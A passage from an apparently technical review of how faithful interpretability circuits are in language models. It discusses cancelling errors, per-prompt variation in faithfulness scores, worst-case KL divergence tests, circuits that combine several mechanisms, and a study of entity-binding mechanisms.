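| One replacement for each equivalent group | 0.5 | 3 |
| Worst replacement for each input | 1 | 3 |

In the XOR case, Shlegeris's adversary can forbid swaps between 01 and 11, which keeps the model wrong on both, and allow swaps between 00 and 10, which makes it wrong half the time on those inputs. The average loss rises to 0.75. But his adversary cannot show that the hypothesis about the sum is false. Random draws within equivalent groups leave the last element equally likely to be +1 or −1, so increases and decreases in the sum always balance. Replacing every last element with +1 breaks this balance and makes the error 2 on half the lists and 4 on the other half, for an average of 3.

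The researcher can expose both only by making the choice separately for each input, and then has to compare each result with the model's loss on the same input. In the XOR dataset, the largest scrubbed loss and the intact model's largest loss are both 1, so comparing only the maximums would show no difference.

However, a maximum is a poor measure of how wrong a hypothesis is. One *Practical Pitfalls* researcher replied that it is less smooth than an average and probably less informative. A nearly true hypothesis with one bad swap could look as bad as one that is wrong everywhere. If swaps also cause small random changes in loss, the largest change found will tend to grow with the number of swaps tried, so a faithful circuit may look worse after a longer search. Researchers can rarely try every combination of swaps, since even ten nodes with 100 permitted replacements each have 100¹⁰, or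 10²⁰, combinations. The worst combination they find shows that the hypothesis can fail at least that badly, but not finding a bad one is weaker evidence that none exists.

### Cancellation inside a single run

Errors can also cancel within one run, where comparing outputs will not reveal them. Suppose three heads add 3, 3 and −3 to the logit difference on every prompt, for a total of 3. A circuit with only the first head also gives 3, so its signed and absolute errors are both zero on every prompt, but it leaves out one head that supports the answer and another that opposes it. The IOI circuit has both kinds of head, called name movers and negative name movers.

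A person choosing heads by hand might find such a combination by chance, but an automated search may favor it, as the commenter on *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* warned. Many methods prune a network by trying to remove as many components as possible while keeping the loss on a task low. That objective does not distinguish components that don't matter from components whose removal causes equal and opposite errors. The commenter had seen this happen when pruning another kind of network graph and suspected that it also affects other recent work, but had not verified this.

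The post examines a method from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). Gao and colleagues train language models in which most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections, and then prune the models to isolate the part responsible for a task. The post reproduces their main results on small tasks of its own. In one task, the model reads the beginning of a sentence about a named person and has to continue it with "he" or "she". A circuit of about 10 nodes did this well.

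The post then replaces the task with a nonsensical one, in which the right continuation is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Without training any weights, pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the right word more than 95% of the time. Although the nonsense task needed a larger circuit than the original task, the result shows that a search can construct a behaviour by choosing what to remove. Comparing outputs with the intact model's would expose this circuit, because its target labels were arbitrary, but would not expose one that pruning had constructed in a similar way to give the model's own answers.

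None of this proves that cancellation is responsible. The post offers another explanation based on layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so the final layer normalisation magnifies them more than it would in the intact network. A few nodes that push weakly toward the right answer can then have a large effect. When the scaling was held at its original values, pruning needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss.

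The commenter proposes ablating varying subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of always ablating all of them. Suppose two of those nodes contribute +2 and −2 to the logit difference. Removing both leaves the logit difference unchanged. Removing each independently with probability one half gives changes of 0, −2, +2 and 0 with equal probability. The average absolute change is 1, which shows that the nodes matter. The average signed change is still zero, so this test also works only if the researcher takes the absolute value of each change before averaging.

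An adversary could choose the subsets instead, but the commenter warns that it may break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise on particular inputs. The commenter's group makes the adversary choose one set of ablations for a whole batch of inputs, so it can't tailor them to the noise in each one.

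## How far published circuits vary from prompt to prompt

Published circuits make sizeable errors on individual prompts, so cancellation can be a practical problem. However, the most extreme per-prompt scores are a poor guide to the size of those errors.

### Recovery on single prompts

Miller and colleagues calculated the IOI circuit's recovery separately for each prompt, mean-ablating nodes much as Wang and colleagues had. The interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the prompts, was as wide as 50 percentage points. If the model's logit difference were 3.56 on every prompt, the circuit's logit difference would vary by about 1.8 across that half. Some of this spread arises because BABA prompts score higher.

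The few recoveries in the tens of thousands of percent must come from prompts where the model's logit difference is close to zero. If the model's logit difference were 3.56, a 20,000% recovery would require the circuit's to be 712, but GPT-2 small's highest logits on IOI prompts are only about 20. Such a score is a poor measure of the error's size, because 20,000% could result from an error of about 3 where the model's logit difference is 0.015, or about 0.3 where it is 0.0015.

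The interquartile range is better evidence because it ignores the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, so a few near-zero denominators hardly affect it. A range of up to 50 points means the circuit's logit difference differs substantially from the model's on many ordinary prompts. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have low variance as well as a good average.

Their evidence on two other circuits is weaker. For the Python documentation (docstring) circuit, they found that the circuit's probability of the correct answer varied a lot between prompts. This measure isn't a ratio, so a small denominator can't inflate it, but the full model's probability presumably varies too, so even a perfect circuit would show some spread. For the circuit that recalls athletes' sports, they report how the results change with the type of ablation but not from prompt to prompt.

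### Extreme scores from small denominators

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined how far small denominators explain extreme per-prompt scores. They tested GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M on IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement. Let *Q* be the change in the measure of behaviour when one goes from a corrupted prompt to the original. Their score for a circuit *C* of a model *M* is its unfaithfulness,

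*U* = |*Q*(*C*) − *Q*(*M*)| / |*Q*(*M*)|,

which is zero for a perfect circuit.

A circuit of 826 edges had an unfaithfulness of about 20 on one subject-verb prompt, even though the researchers had searched for a circuit for that prompt alone. Averaging over other prompts during the search therefore cannot explain the score. For the same prompt, a circuit of 31 edges scored 0.267, and a larger one scored around 80.

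The measure for this task is the probability of correct verb forms minus the probability of incorrect ones, which always lies between −1 and 1. The circuit and the model can therefore differ by at most 2, and a score of 80 is possible only if |*Q*(*M*)| is 0.025 or less. Changing the subject from singular to plural hardly affected the model's preference, so there was very little behaviour for a circuit to reproduce.

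More generally, unfaithfulness tended to be highest where |*Q*(*M*)| was smallest, while the gap between circuit and model before division tended to grow with |*Q*(*M*)|. Wu and colleagues propose that when a prompt produces a stronger preference, the most important edges contribute much more and the rest only slightly more, which they call selective contribution scaling. A circuit with a fixed number of edges would therefore leave out a larger share of the total contribution when the preference is weak.

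They describe the variation as "largely benign". That is reasonable if the concern is whether the circuit's outputs differ wildly from the model's, but a small error can still matter when explaining a particular answer. If the model favours a plural verb by 0.02 and the circuit is off by 0.05 towards the singular, the circuit favours a singular verb by 0.03, so it doesn't explain why the model favoured the plural.

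### A million pairs of prompts

KL divergence avoids this problem because it does not divide by the model's preference. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used it to look for the worst failures of the IOI, docstring and Greater-Than circuits. For each task, they sampled 1,000 clean prompts and 1,000 corrupted ones and tested all one million pairs. For each pair, they resample-ablated the edges outside the circuit using values from the corrupted prompt, then measured the KL divergence of the circuit's predictions from the full model's.

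Earlier tests had matched the prompts more closely. In IOI, the corrupted prompt had the same place and object as the clean one. In the docstring task, only the parameter names differed. In Greater-Than, the event and the century stayed the same. An appendix repeats the test on a million pairs matched this way.

| Circuit and pairing | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
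| Docstring, free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than, free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| IOI, matched | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring, matched | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than, matched | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With free pairing, the averages are already bad, so this is not a case of a good average hiding a bad tail. A divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit typically gives the words the model predicts about 1/170 of the probability that the model gives them. The IOI maximum is 5.6 standard deviations above the mean, not much more than the roughly 4.9 expected for the maximum of a million independent draws from a normal distribution.

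Free pairing also changes what the circuit has to do. If the clean prompt is about a necklace and the corrupted one is about a drink, the ablation removes information about the object as well as the names. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend this by arguing that the published explanation of the IOI circuit does not depend on the object or the place. But that explanation covers only the choice between two names, while KL divergence compares the probabilities of every possible next word. In many of the worst pairs, the circuit's most likely next word is "them", which is little evidence of how it chooses between the names.

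The free-pairing results are also puzzling, because in two of the ten worst IOI pairs the circuit ranks the model's own answer first despite divergences of 13.50 and 13.35. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the top-ranked token must have a probability of at least 1/50,257. With natural logarithms, that token can add at most 10.8 to the divergence. Other tokens are unlikely to make up the difference, because the model gives its answer at least 90 times the probability of any of them. The listed outputs may come from different runs than the scored ones, so the exact free-pairing figures deserve some caution.

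The matched test is better evidence that an average can hide serious failures. The IOI circuit's mean divergence falls to 0.59, but its maximum is 15 times the mean and 15.5 standard deviations above it. For the docstring circuit, the maximum is 9.2 standard deviations above the mean.

### What the worst pairs have in common

With free pairing, the IOI circuit did especially badly when the gift was romantic. The clean prompt mentions a kiss in four of the ten worst pairs and a necklace in two. Across all the pairs, these two objects also had particularly high divergences in the tail. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in ordinary contexts and become active in romantic ones.

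However, the ten pairs contain only six different clean prompts, three of which are about a basketball. In all ten pairs, the answer is a woman's name, the giver has a man's name, and the corrupted prompt contains only men's names, so gender may also contribute to the failures.

In some matched pairs, the circuit fails at the choice it is supposed to explain. In one, Jacob gives a necklace to Stephen. The model ranks "Stephen" first, but the circuit ranks "Jacob" first, with a logit 6.5 above that of any other word. In all ten of the worst matched pairs that the researchers list, the circuit ranks the giver's name above the recipient's. In three of the ten, the corrupted prompt contains the giver's name, so its activations may have promoted the wrong answer, but this cannot explain the other seven.

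The docstring failures depended more on the corrupted prompt. Seven of the ten worst examples with freely paired prompts used the same corrupted function, which had a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit ranked "file" first, although the clean prompt did not contain it. The researchers infer that components outside the circuit strongly influence the answer, perhaps only for certain inputs. With matched prompts, the circuit's wrong answers were more often parameters from the clean prompt.

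The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Even in its ten worst freely paired examples, its top-ranked year matched the model's. Those examples mostly had a late starting year, such as 1694, which permits only five later years in the century. Every corrupted prompt had a year ending in 01, which permits 98. If the model spread its probability evenly over the permitted years, the divergence between its predictions for the two prompts would be ln(98/5), or about 3.0. The difference in the number of valid answers could therefore explain much, but not all, of the maximum of 5.31.

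### How many samples are enough

A sample's 95th percentile may be lower than the true one, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso derive an upper bound that holds with a chosen confidence. Take *n* independent samples, sort them from smallest to largest, and use the value at position

*k* = ⌈(*p* + ε) × *n*⌉,

where *p* is the percentile written as a proportion, ε is a safety margin, and the brackets mean rounding up. This value is too low only if at least *k* samples fall below the true percentile. Each sample does so with probability *p*, so the number that do follows a binomial distribution:

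Pr(the bound holds) = Pr(Binomial(*n*, *p*) ≤ *k* − 1).

For the 95th percentile, a margin of 0.01 and 95% confidence require 1,282 samples. The bound is then the 1,231st-smallest divergence (the 52nd-largest). On average, about 1,218 samples fall below the true 95th percentile, with a standard deviation of about 8. The chance that 1,231 or more do, which would make the bound too low, is at most 5%. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler but looser, and would require 14,979 samples.

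The million freely mixed pairs are not independent, because each prompt appears in 1,000 of them. The researchers therefore treat them as 1,000 independent samples, which gives 92% confidence for the 95th percentile with the same margin. They sampled the matched pairs independently, so the formula applies to those directly.

Even then, the bound puts no limit on the worst 5% of cases. It also applies to pairs of clean and corrupted prompts rather than to individual clean prompts. In the free test, if the circuit failed on one clean prompt with every corrupted prompt, those failures would make up only 0.1% of the pairs.

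The bound covers only the distribution the researchers sampled. Their IOI prompts used eight objects (a ring, kiss, bone, basketball, computer, necklace, drink and snack), so sampling more of these prompts would not bound the errors on prompts with any other object.

### Mistakes that the circuit does not reproduce

The circuit fits worse on prompts about romantic gifts, and also on the broader class of prompts that the model gets wrong. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) generated 100,000 IOI prompts, of which GPT-2 small answered 884 incorrectly. They tested the published circuit on all 884 and on 10,000 of the others.

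Under mean ablation, the circuit had a normalised faithfulness of 0.956. It gave the model's answer on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right but reproduced only 15.2% of the model's mistakes. Because the model rarely made mistakes, the circuit agreed with it on about 98.8% of all prompts. A rule that always chose the correct name would have agreed with the model on 99.1% of prompts while reproducing none of its mistakes.

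The model's mistakes tend to be close calls, so small errors in the circuit could easily change the answer. To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues paired 805 mistakes with correct answers that the model had preferred by a similar margin. The circuit reproduced 94.9% of these correct answers but only 14.8% of the mistakes, so close calls explain very little of the gap. A circuit that pushed toward the correct name on nearly every prompt, regardless of the model's answer, would produce this result.

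They then looked for the missing influences by restoring the outputs of omitted heads at particular token positions. Sixty-three additions raised the share of mistakes reproduced on new prompts from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions with a similar structure reproduced at most 41.3% of the mistakes.

The extended circuit reproduced 137 mistakes that the original had missed. For each one, the researchers replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they read from a version of the sentence about a snack. This restored the correct answer in 107 of the 137 cases. This supports the suspicion that components outside the IOI circuit respond to the object, but it does not show that romance is the relevant feature.

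### Larger models

Zhang and colleagues also tested automatically discovered circuits in models with up to 8 billion parameters, using subtraction problems and multiple-choice science questions from the ARC dataset. In Gemma-2 2B, a circuit with 1% of the model's edges reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers on the harder ARC questions but only 54.4% of its wrong ones. Despite this gap, the method had a good aggregate score on the task, with a CMD of 0.055, where 0 is ideal.

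In some of these cases, close calls (answers with small margins) explain more of the gap between correct and wrong answers than they do in IOI. On the harder questions, a Llama-3.1 8B circuit with 2% of the edges reproduced 80.0% of correct answers and 54.9% of wrong ones, but only 46.7% of the correct answers whose margins were similar to those of the wrong ones. This circuit was worse at close calls in general, whether the model's answer was right or wrong. On the easier questions, Gemma-2 2B circuits with 5% to 20% of the edges still had gaps of 15 to 21 points after matching correct and wrong answers by margin.

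Rai and colleagues provide less direct evidence about the spread. They repeatedly resampled their 200-prompt test sets and compared pairs of scores for the same circuit. For sequence completion, the 95th percentile of the difference was between 2.8 and 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. If each score behaves like an average over 200 independent prompts, the standard deviation of the difference is one-tenth of the standard deviation across prompts, which would then be roughly 14 to 38 points. This rough estimate suggests that considerable variation between prompts is not limited to IOI.

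### Variable fit and variable mechanism

A circuit may fit some prompts better than others because the network uses different mechanisms on them, but fit can also vary when the mechanism stays the same. Suppose the network combines the same contributions in the same way on every prompt. The circuit's components always contribute 3 to the logit difference, and one omitted head contributes between −1 and 1, depending on the object. As the model's logit difference rises from 2 to 4, the circuit's recovery falls from 150% to 75%.

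A circuit could also fit every prompt equally well while using different mechanisms for different prompts. For example, it might contain one mechanism for ABBA prompts and another for BABA prompts, and recover 90% of the logit difference on every prompt.

Wu and colleagues found evidence that a circuit's edges and its faithfulness can vary separately. Within a template, the circuits they found for individual prompts were mostly very similar, but their unfaithfulness scores varied widely. Across templates for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups that shared almost no edges. Average unfaithfulness was below 0.2 at the circuit size they compared, so circuits can differ this much without fitting poorly on average. Different edges may still carry out the same computation, so this does not establish that the mechanisms differed.

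The IOI mistakes are mainly evidence of missing influences on a shared set of heads. Zhang and colleagues took the altered signal from the heads that normally steer name movers away from the repeated name and inserted it into the original circuit. This alone reproduced 120 of the 137 additional mistakes. The existing name movers could produce the wrong answer once they received the altered signal, so no separate set of heads was needed.

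When a circuit fits other prompts poorly, researchers can restore omitted components and trace what changes. If the restored components mainly adjust signals between the original ones, the circuit was probably incomplete. If they produce the answer even when the original components are disabled, they may form an alternative mechanism. Researchers would then need to check that the intact network uses this mechanism on those prompts, since backup heads can also take over when other heads are disabled.

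## One faithful circuit can combine several mechanisms

A circuit that combines several mechanisms can score well on every prompt, without errors cancelling across prompts. A faithfulness test checks only whether the circuit is sufficient, meaning that it reproduces the model's behaviour when the researcher ablates everything else. A circuit with one mechanism for half the inputs and another for the rest is sufficient on all of them.

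### Minimality and completeness

Suppose a network handles the two IOI name orders separately. One pair of heads, P, adds 4 to the logit difference on ABBA prompts and nothing on BABA prompts. Another pair, Q, does the reverse. The second head in each pair depends on the first, so removing either head disables the pair. Nothing else in the network affects the logit difference.

| Heads left in the circuit | ABBA | BABA | Average |
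|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| P and Q, minus one head of P | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| P and Q, minus one head of Q | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The four-head circuit matches the network on every prompt, so even comparing them prompt by prompt reveals no error. It also meets the two other criteria that Wang and colleagues proposed for circuits, minimality and completeness.

A circuit is minimal if it contains no irrelevant nodes. For every node *v* in the circuit *C*, there must be some set *K* of other nodes in *C* that makes this score large:

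|*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)|

*F* is the average logit difference, and "\" comes before the nodes that are knocked out. In the example, *K* can be empty. Removing any one head lowers the average from 4 to 2, so all four heads are necessary, though each matters on only half the prompts.

In the published IOI circuit, every node has a minimality score of at least 1% of the model's average logit difference. If the logit difference is the same on all prompts, a node could get the same 1% score either by contributing slightly to every prompt or by being indispensable on one prompt in a hundred.

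Completeness requires the circuit to contain all the nodes that the network uses for the task. For every subset *K* of the circuit, the circuit and the full model *M* should still agree after the researcher knocks *K* out of both, so this score should be small:

|*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)|

The four-head circuit has a score of zero for every *K*, because the rest of the network contributes nothing.

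Completeness adds a check for mechanisms that the circuit leaves out. Wang and colleagues imagine a network that runs two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can produce the answer alone. One of them by itself is perfectly faithful. But if *K* is that whole circuit, removing it leaves nothing of the circuit, while the model still succeeds by using the other one. A complete circuit has to include both. Completeness therefore favours circuits that combine mechanisms, but none of the three criteria requires researchers to say which mechanism works on which inputs.

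Completeness is also hard to test, because the number of subsets grows exponentially with the size of the circuit. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and all the incompleteness scores were small. They then built subsets one node at a time to maximize the score, which reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own definition. Wang and colleagues could not interpret the high-scoring subsets, which usually mixed several classes of heads.

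In a post about these criteria on the forum LessWrong, Niels and Iván give an example with backup components. Node A does half of a task, and either B₁ or B₂ can do the other half, but B₁ normally suppresses B₂. The circuits {A, B₁} and {A, B₂} are both faithful and minimal, although B₂ does nothing in the intact network. Only {A, B₁, B₂} is also complete. Niels and Iván think one can argue either way about whether a circuit should have to include its backups. It should include them if the aim is to predict what the network does when parts of it fail. {A, B₁} better explains an ordinary run, but it isn't complete, and faithfulness doesn't distinguish it from {A, B₂}.

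Their post also shows that a minimal circuit is not always the smallest one that works. Suppose node A does the whole task, while two other nodes always output −1 and +1. Zero-ablating either of these two alone spoils the answer, so all three nodes pass the minimality test. But the two outputs cancel, so a researcher could remove both nodes together and keep only A.

### Averaging edge scores

Automatic search methods can build a combined circuit without anyone intending it. They give each edge *e* a score *s*(*e*; *x*) for its effect on each prompt *x*, then average over the *n* prompts in the dataset:

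*s*(*e*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *s*(*e*; *xᵢ*)

The method then ranks the edges by their averages and keeps the highest, usually enough to reach a faithfulness of 80% or more. Rai and colleagues point out that the method doesn't check whether the network processes all the prompts in the same way, and that it returns one circuit even if the network processes them differently.

If a mechanism operates on a fraction *p* of the prompts, and one of its edges scores *a* on those prompts and zero on the rest, the edge's average score is *p* × *a*. How often the mechanism operates can therefore matter as much as how important it is when it does.

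| Edge | Score where it matters | Share of prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a common mechanism | 0.50 | 90% | 0.45 |
| Slightly useful everywhere | 0.08 | 100% | 0.08 |
| Part of a rare mechanism | 0.50 | 10% | 0.05 |

If the cutoff is 0.06, the circuit includes the slightly useful edge and omits the rare mechanism. It can still recover 90% of the behaviour and meet the 80% target. If two mechanisms each served half the prompts, each one's important edge would average 0.25, and the method would keep both. Averaging therefore tends to merge common mechanisms into one circuit and drop rare ones.

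### Mixing two tasks on purpose

Rai and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by mixing prompts from tasks that a model presumably handles in different ways. The tasks were IOI, addition, entity binding and sequence completion. An entity binding prompt lists objects and their boxes, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. For example, if the prompt puts a key in box D and a rose in box C, the model should complete a sentence about what box D contains with "key". In sequence completion, the model continues a repeated list of names.

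For each pair of tasks, they searched for circuits on 600 prompts from one task, 600 from the other, and an equal mixture that also had 600. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. They then tested it on 200 new prompts from each task, using the normalised faithfulness formula. Their main search method, EAP-IG, estimates the effect of ablating each edge from gradients. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the results for addition and entity binding were as follows:

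| Circuit from | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, but the joint circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit for that task alone. Its 0.10 advantage on entity binding is small enough that resampling the test prompts could produce it. If both tasks counted equally, the joint circuit's average would be 0.81, which meets the usual 80% target.

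The joint circuit's edges suggest that it combines the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, and 2% in neither. If the joint circuit relied on a shared mechanism that the single-task searches had missed, it would probably have many edges found in neither single-task circuit. Across all mixtures, models and search methods, 88% to 99% of the joint circuit's edges appeared in at least one of the single-task circuits.

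The same thing happened in other models. In GPT-2 small, the sequence completion circuit scored −0.47 on IOI, and the IOI circuit scored 0.24 on sequence completion. The joint circuit scored 0.63 on both. Rai and colleagues repeated this comparison with direct edge ablation, which doesn't rely on gradients, and the joint circuit again worked on both tasks, scoring 0.84 on IOI and 0.46 on sequence completion.

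A joint circuit does not always combine mechanisms, however. With EAP, a cruder gradient method, the joint circuit for addition and entity binding in Llama scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it was in effect a circuit for addition alone. The equal-weight average would be about 0.40, low enough to reveal the failure, but when a circuit does combine mechanisms, the overall score gives no sign of it.

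The proportions of the mixture also matter. In GPT-2 small, when IOI made up 30% of the prompts, the joint circuit's score on IOI was 88% of the dedicated IOI circuit's score. At 40%, the two circuits scored the same. A circuit may therefore include only part of a mechanism that the model uses on a small minority of prompts.

### Variants of a single task

Researchers wouldn't normally search for one circuit that both adds numbers and finds objects in boxes, so a more practical question is whether prompts for a single task can differ in the same way. Rai and colleagues made 32 variants of their four tasks, each changing the complexity, the wording or the kind of words used. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants.

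Let *f*(*Cᵢ*, *Dⱼ*) be the faithfulness of variant *i*'s circuit on variant *j*'s test prompts. The shortfall is how much worse it does than variant *j*'s own circuit:

Δ(*i* → *j*) = *f*(*Cⱼ*, *Dⱼ*) − *f*(*Cᵢ*, *Dⱼ*)

Scores vary with the choice of test prompts, so Rai and colleagues count a shortfall as a failure only if it exceeds both variants' noise floors. A variant's noise floor is the 95th percentile of the differences between its own circuit's scores on pairs of resampled test sets. The median floor is 5.6 percentage points.

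They compared 136 pairs of variants in three models:

| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task. Transfer was one-way for some pairs, including the two IOI name orders in GPT-2 small. The BABA circuit scored 0.55 on ABBA prompts, close to the ABBA circuit's 0.59, but the ABBA circuit scored 0.52 on BABA prompts, well below the BABA circuit's 0.85.

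Some of the largest failures involve an object's position in a list of eight. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object scored only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the eighth-object circuit scored 0.93 on those same questions. (Rai and colleagues say the first-object circuit fell from 0.93 on its own prompts, but their full results give it 0.80 there.) The eighth-object circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first object, so this pair counts as one-way transfer.

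That 1.22 shows a weakness in the rule. It penalises only shortfalls, so a circuit that greatly exaggerates the model's preference counts as transferring successfully. In an extreme case, also in Qwen, the circuit for lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, where the dedicated circuit scored 1.11. A score of 1.98 is nearly as far from the model's behaviour as a score of zero, so a rule that also penalised overshoots would count some of the one-way pairs as failing in both directions.

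The rule can also count very small differences as failures. The noise floors for addition are only 1.3 to 3.1 points, and every transferred addition circuit scored at least 0.90. The two one-way results for addition come from shortfalls of about 3 points, which are weak evidence of a different mechanism.

Rai and colleagues give the most weight to the seven pairs that fail in both directions. Three of these compare ordinary names to labels such as "Person X" in IOI, one in each model. A fourth compares IOI prompts with three people to prompts with an extra sentence. The other three compare the eighth object in a list to an earlier one. Some of these failures are large in only one direction. For example, the pair of fourth and eighth objects in Qwen has shortfalls of 30.1 and 5.9 points, and the noise floor is 5.3.

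### What a failed transfer can mean

Rai and colleagues offer two explanations for one-way transfer. One variant's mechanism may include everything the other needs, as a procedure for adding three numbers might include a procedure for adding two. Or the variants may have different mechanisms that partly overlap.

A third possible explanation is that both variants use the same mechanism, but the fixed limit of 5% of edges leaves part of it out of one circuit. This could happen if an edge that both variants use ranks just inside the top 5% for one and just outside it for the other. The circuit without the edge may do well on its own prompts, where the edge matters less, but fail on the other variant's. The circuit with the edge works on both. Enlarging the failing circuit would help to test this explanation. If adding a few edges repairs it, as adding only 10 did for the IOI circuit on DoubleIO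 prompts, the search probably missed part of a shared mechanism.

Results on passive IOI sentences in GPT-2 small are good evidence that the search leaves out useful edges. The circuit found on BABA prompts scored 0.85 on these sentences, while the circuit found on the passive sentences themselves scored 0.52. Both had the same number of edges, so the search on passive sentences missed a much better circuit of that size.

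The noise floor doesn't account for this, because it holds the circuit fixed and varies only the test prompts. A new search on other prompts from the same variant could return a different circuit. Rai and colleagues measure how similar two circuits are by their Jaccard overlap, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits from two halves of the same variant's data had an overlap of only 0.58. The median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways. Overlap is therefore evidence of different mechanisms only in the last group, and even those circuits overlap much more than random ones would (0.026).

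A 5% limit also allows far more edges in a large model than in a small one. It allows about 1,600 in GPT-2 small but roughly 50,000 in Llama-3.1-8B, which leaves plenty of room for several mechanisms. A tighter limit might exclude some of them more often.

### Grouping prompts before the search

Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts into groups and finding a circuit for each, an approach they call Data-driven Circuit Discovery. Their implementation sorts prompts by their edge scores, before any averaging:

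1. For each prompt, score every edge and keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score, ignoring signs.
2. Represent the prompt as a list of ones and zeros that records which edges are in the set, and compress the list to 20 numbers.
3. Use *k*-means clustering to group prompts with similar numbers.
4. Run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

The clustering algorithm receives no information about which task or variant a prompt belongs to. As a control, Rai and colleagues divided the prompts at random into groups of the same sizes and found a circuit for each group.

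In all three models, each cluster the method produced contained prompts from only one task. Of GPT-2 small's seven clusters, four were for IOI and three for sequence completion. The sequence completion circuits scored well on sequence completion and near zero on almost all IOI prompts, and the IOI circuits did the opposite. The random control groups each contained prompts from both tasks, and their circuits worked on both. This again shows that a search on mixed data can produce a combined circuit.

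Results within a task were less clear. For the seven pairs that failed both ways, all the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity binding prompts fell into clusters dominated by one variant, versus 50% expected from random assignment. The clusters' circuits clearly worked on different variants in four of the seven pairs, and a fifth pair showed a weaker pattern. Random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. Among the other 129 pairs, the clusters' circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups.

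The within-task tests also gave the algorithm the right number of clusters. When it had to choose the number itself, it typically chose about 10 clusters for only two or three variants. The results therefore show that the edge scores contain information about some differences between variants, but not that the method can determine how many mechanisms a task has.

Clusters can also reflect differences that don't affect transfer. In Llama, the method perfectly separated sums of two numbers from sums of three, yet the circuit for each variant did just as well on the other variant as the other's own circuit. Rai and colleagues therefore treat clusters as hypotheses that need further testing.

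### Three mechanisms for entity binding

Stronger evidence of several mechanisms within one task comes from a study that did not compare circuits at all. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined how language models retrieve one item from a list of pairs. They distinguish three possible mechanisms:

- The positional mechanism retrieves the answer by its clause's place in the list, such as the second clause.
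- The lexical mechanism uses the word in the question to find the clause that contains it.
- The reflexive mechanism follows a pointer to the answer word itself.

The reflexive mechanism makes sense because attention cannot move information to earlier positions. In "Tim loves tea", the network can copy a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea", then retrieve that pointer when asked "Who loves tea?" It cannot copy "tea" back to the position of "Tim", where a later lookup could use it.

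On an ordinary prompt, all three lead to the same answer, so the output does not show which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore designed pairs of prompts for which the mechanisms make different predictions:

- Original: "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?"
- Alternative: "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?"

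They ran the model on the alternative prompt and stored the residual stream at the last token in a layer just before the model retrieves the answer. They then inserted this vector into a run on the original prompt, a procedure called an interchange intervention.

| If the model relies on | The inserted vector carries | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Position | "The second clause" | jam |
| The word in the question | "Ann" | ale |
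| A pointer to the answer | A pointer to "pie" | pie |
| None of these | Nothing relevant | tea |

An answer of "pie" could also mean that the vector already contained the answer rather than a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the alternative prompt so that its answer was "cod", a word that does not appear in the original prompt. The model did not answer "cod". This is what one would expect if the vector contained a pointer, because the pointer would have nothing to point to. When they inserted the vector one layer later, after retrieval, the model did answer "cod".

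When the list had 20 clauses, the positional mechanism controlled the answer if the inserted position was near the start or end. For positions in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. There, the reflexive mechanism mattered more when the answer was the first item in its clause, and the lexical mechanism mattered more when the answer was the last. The pattern held in nine models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters.

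To test whether all three mechanisms were necessary, the researchers fitted a simple formula to the model's preferences. The score it gives the candidate answer in clause *i* is

*Yᵢ* = *w*ₚₒₛ × *N*(*i*; *P*, σ²) + *w*ₗₑₓ × [*i* = *L*] + *w*ᵣₑ𝒻 × [*i* = *R*].

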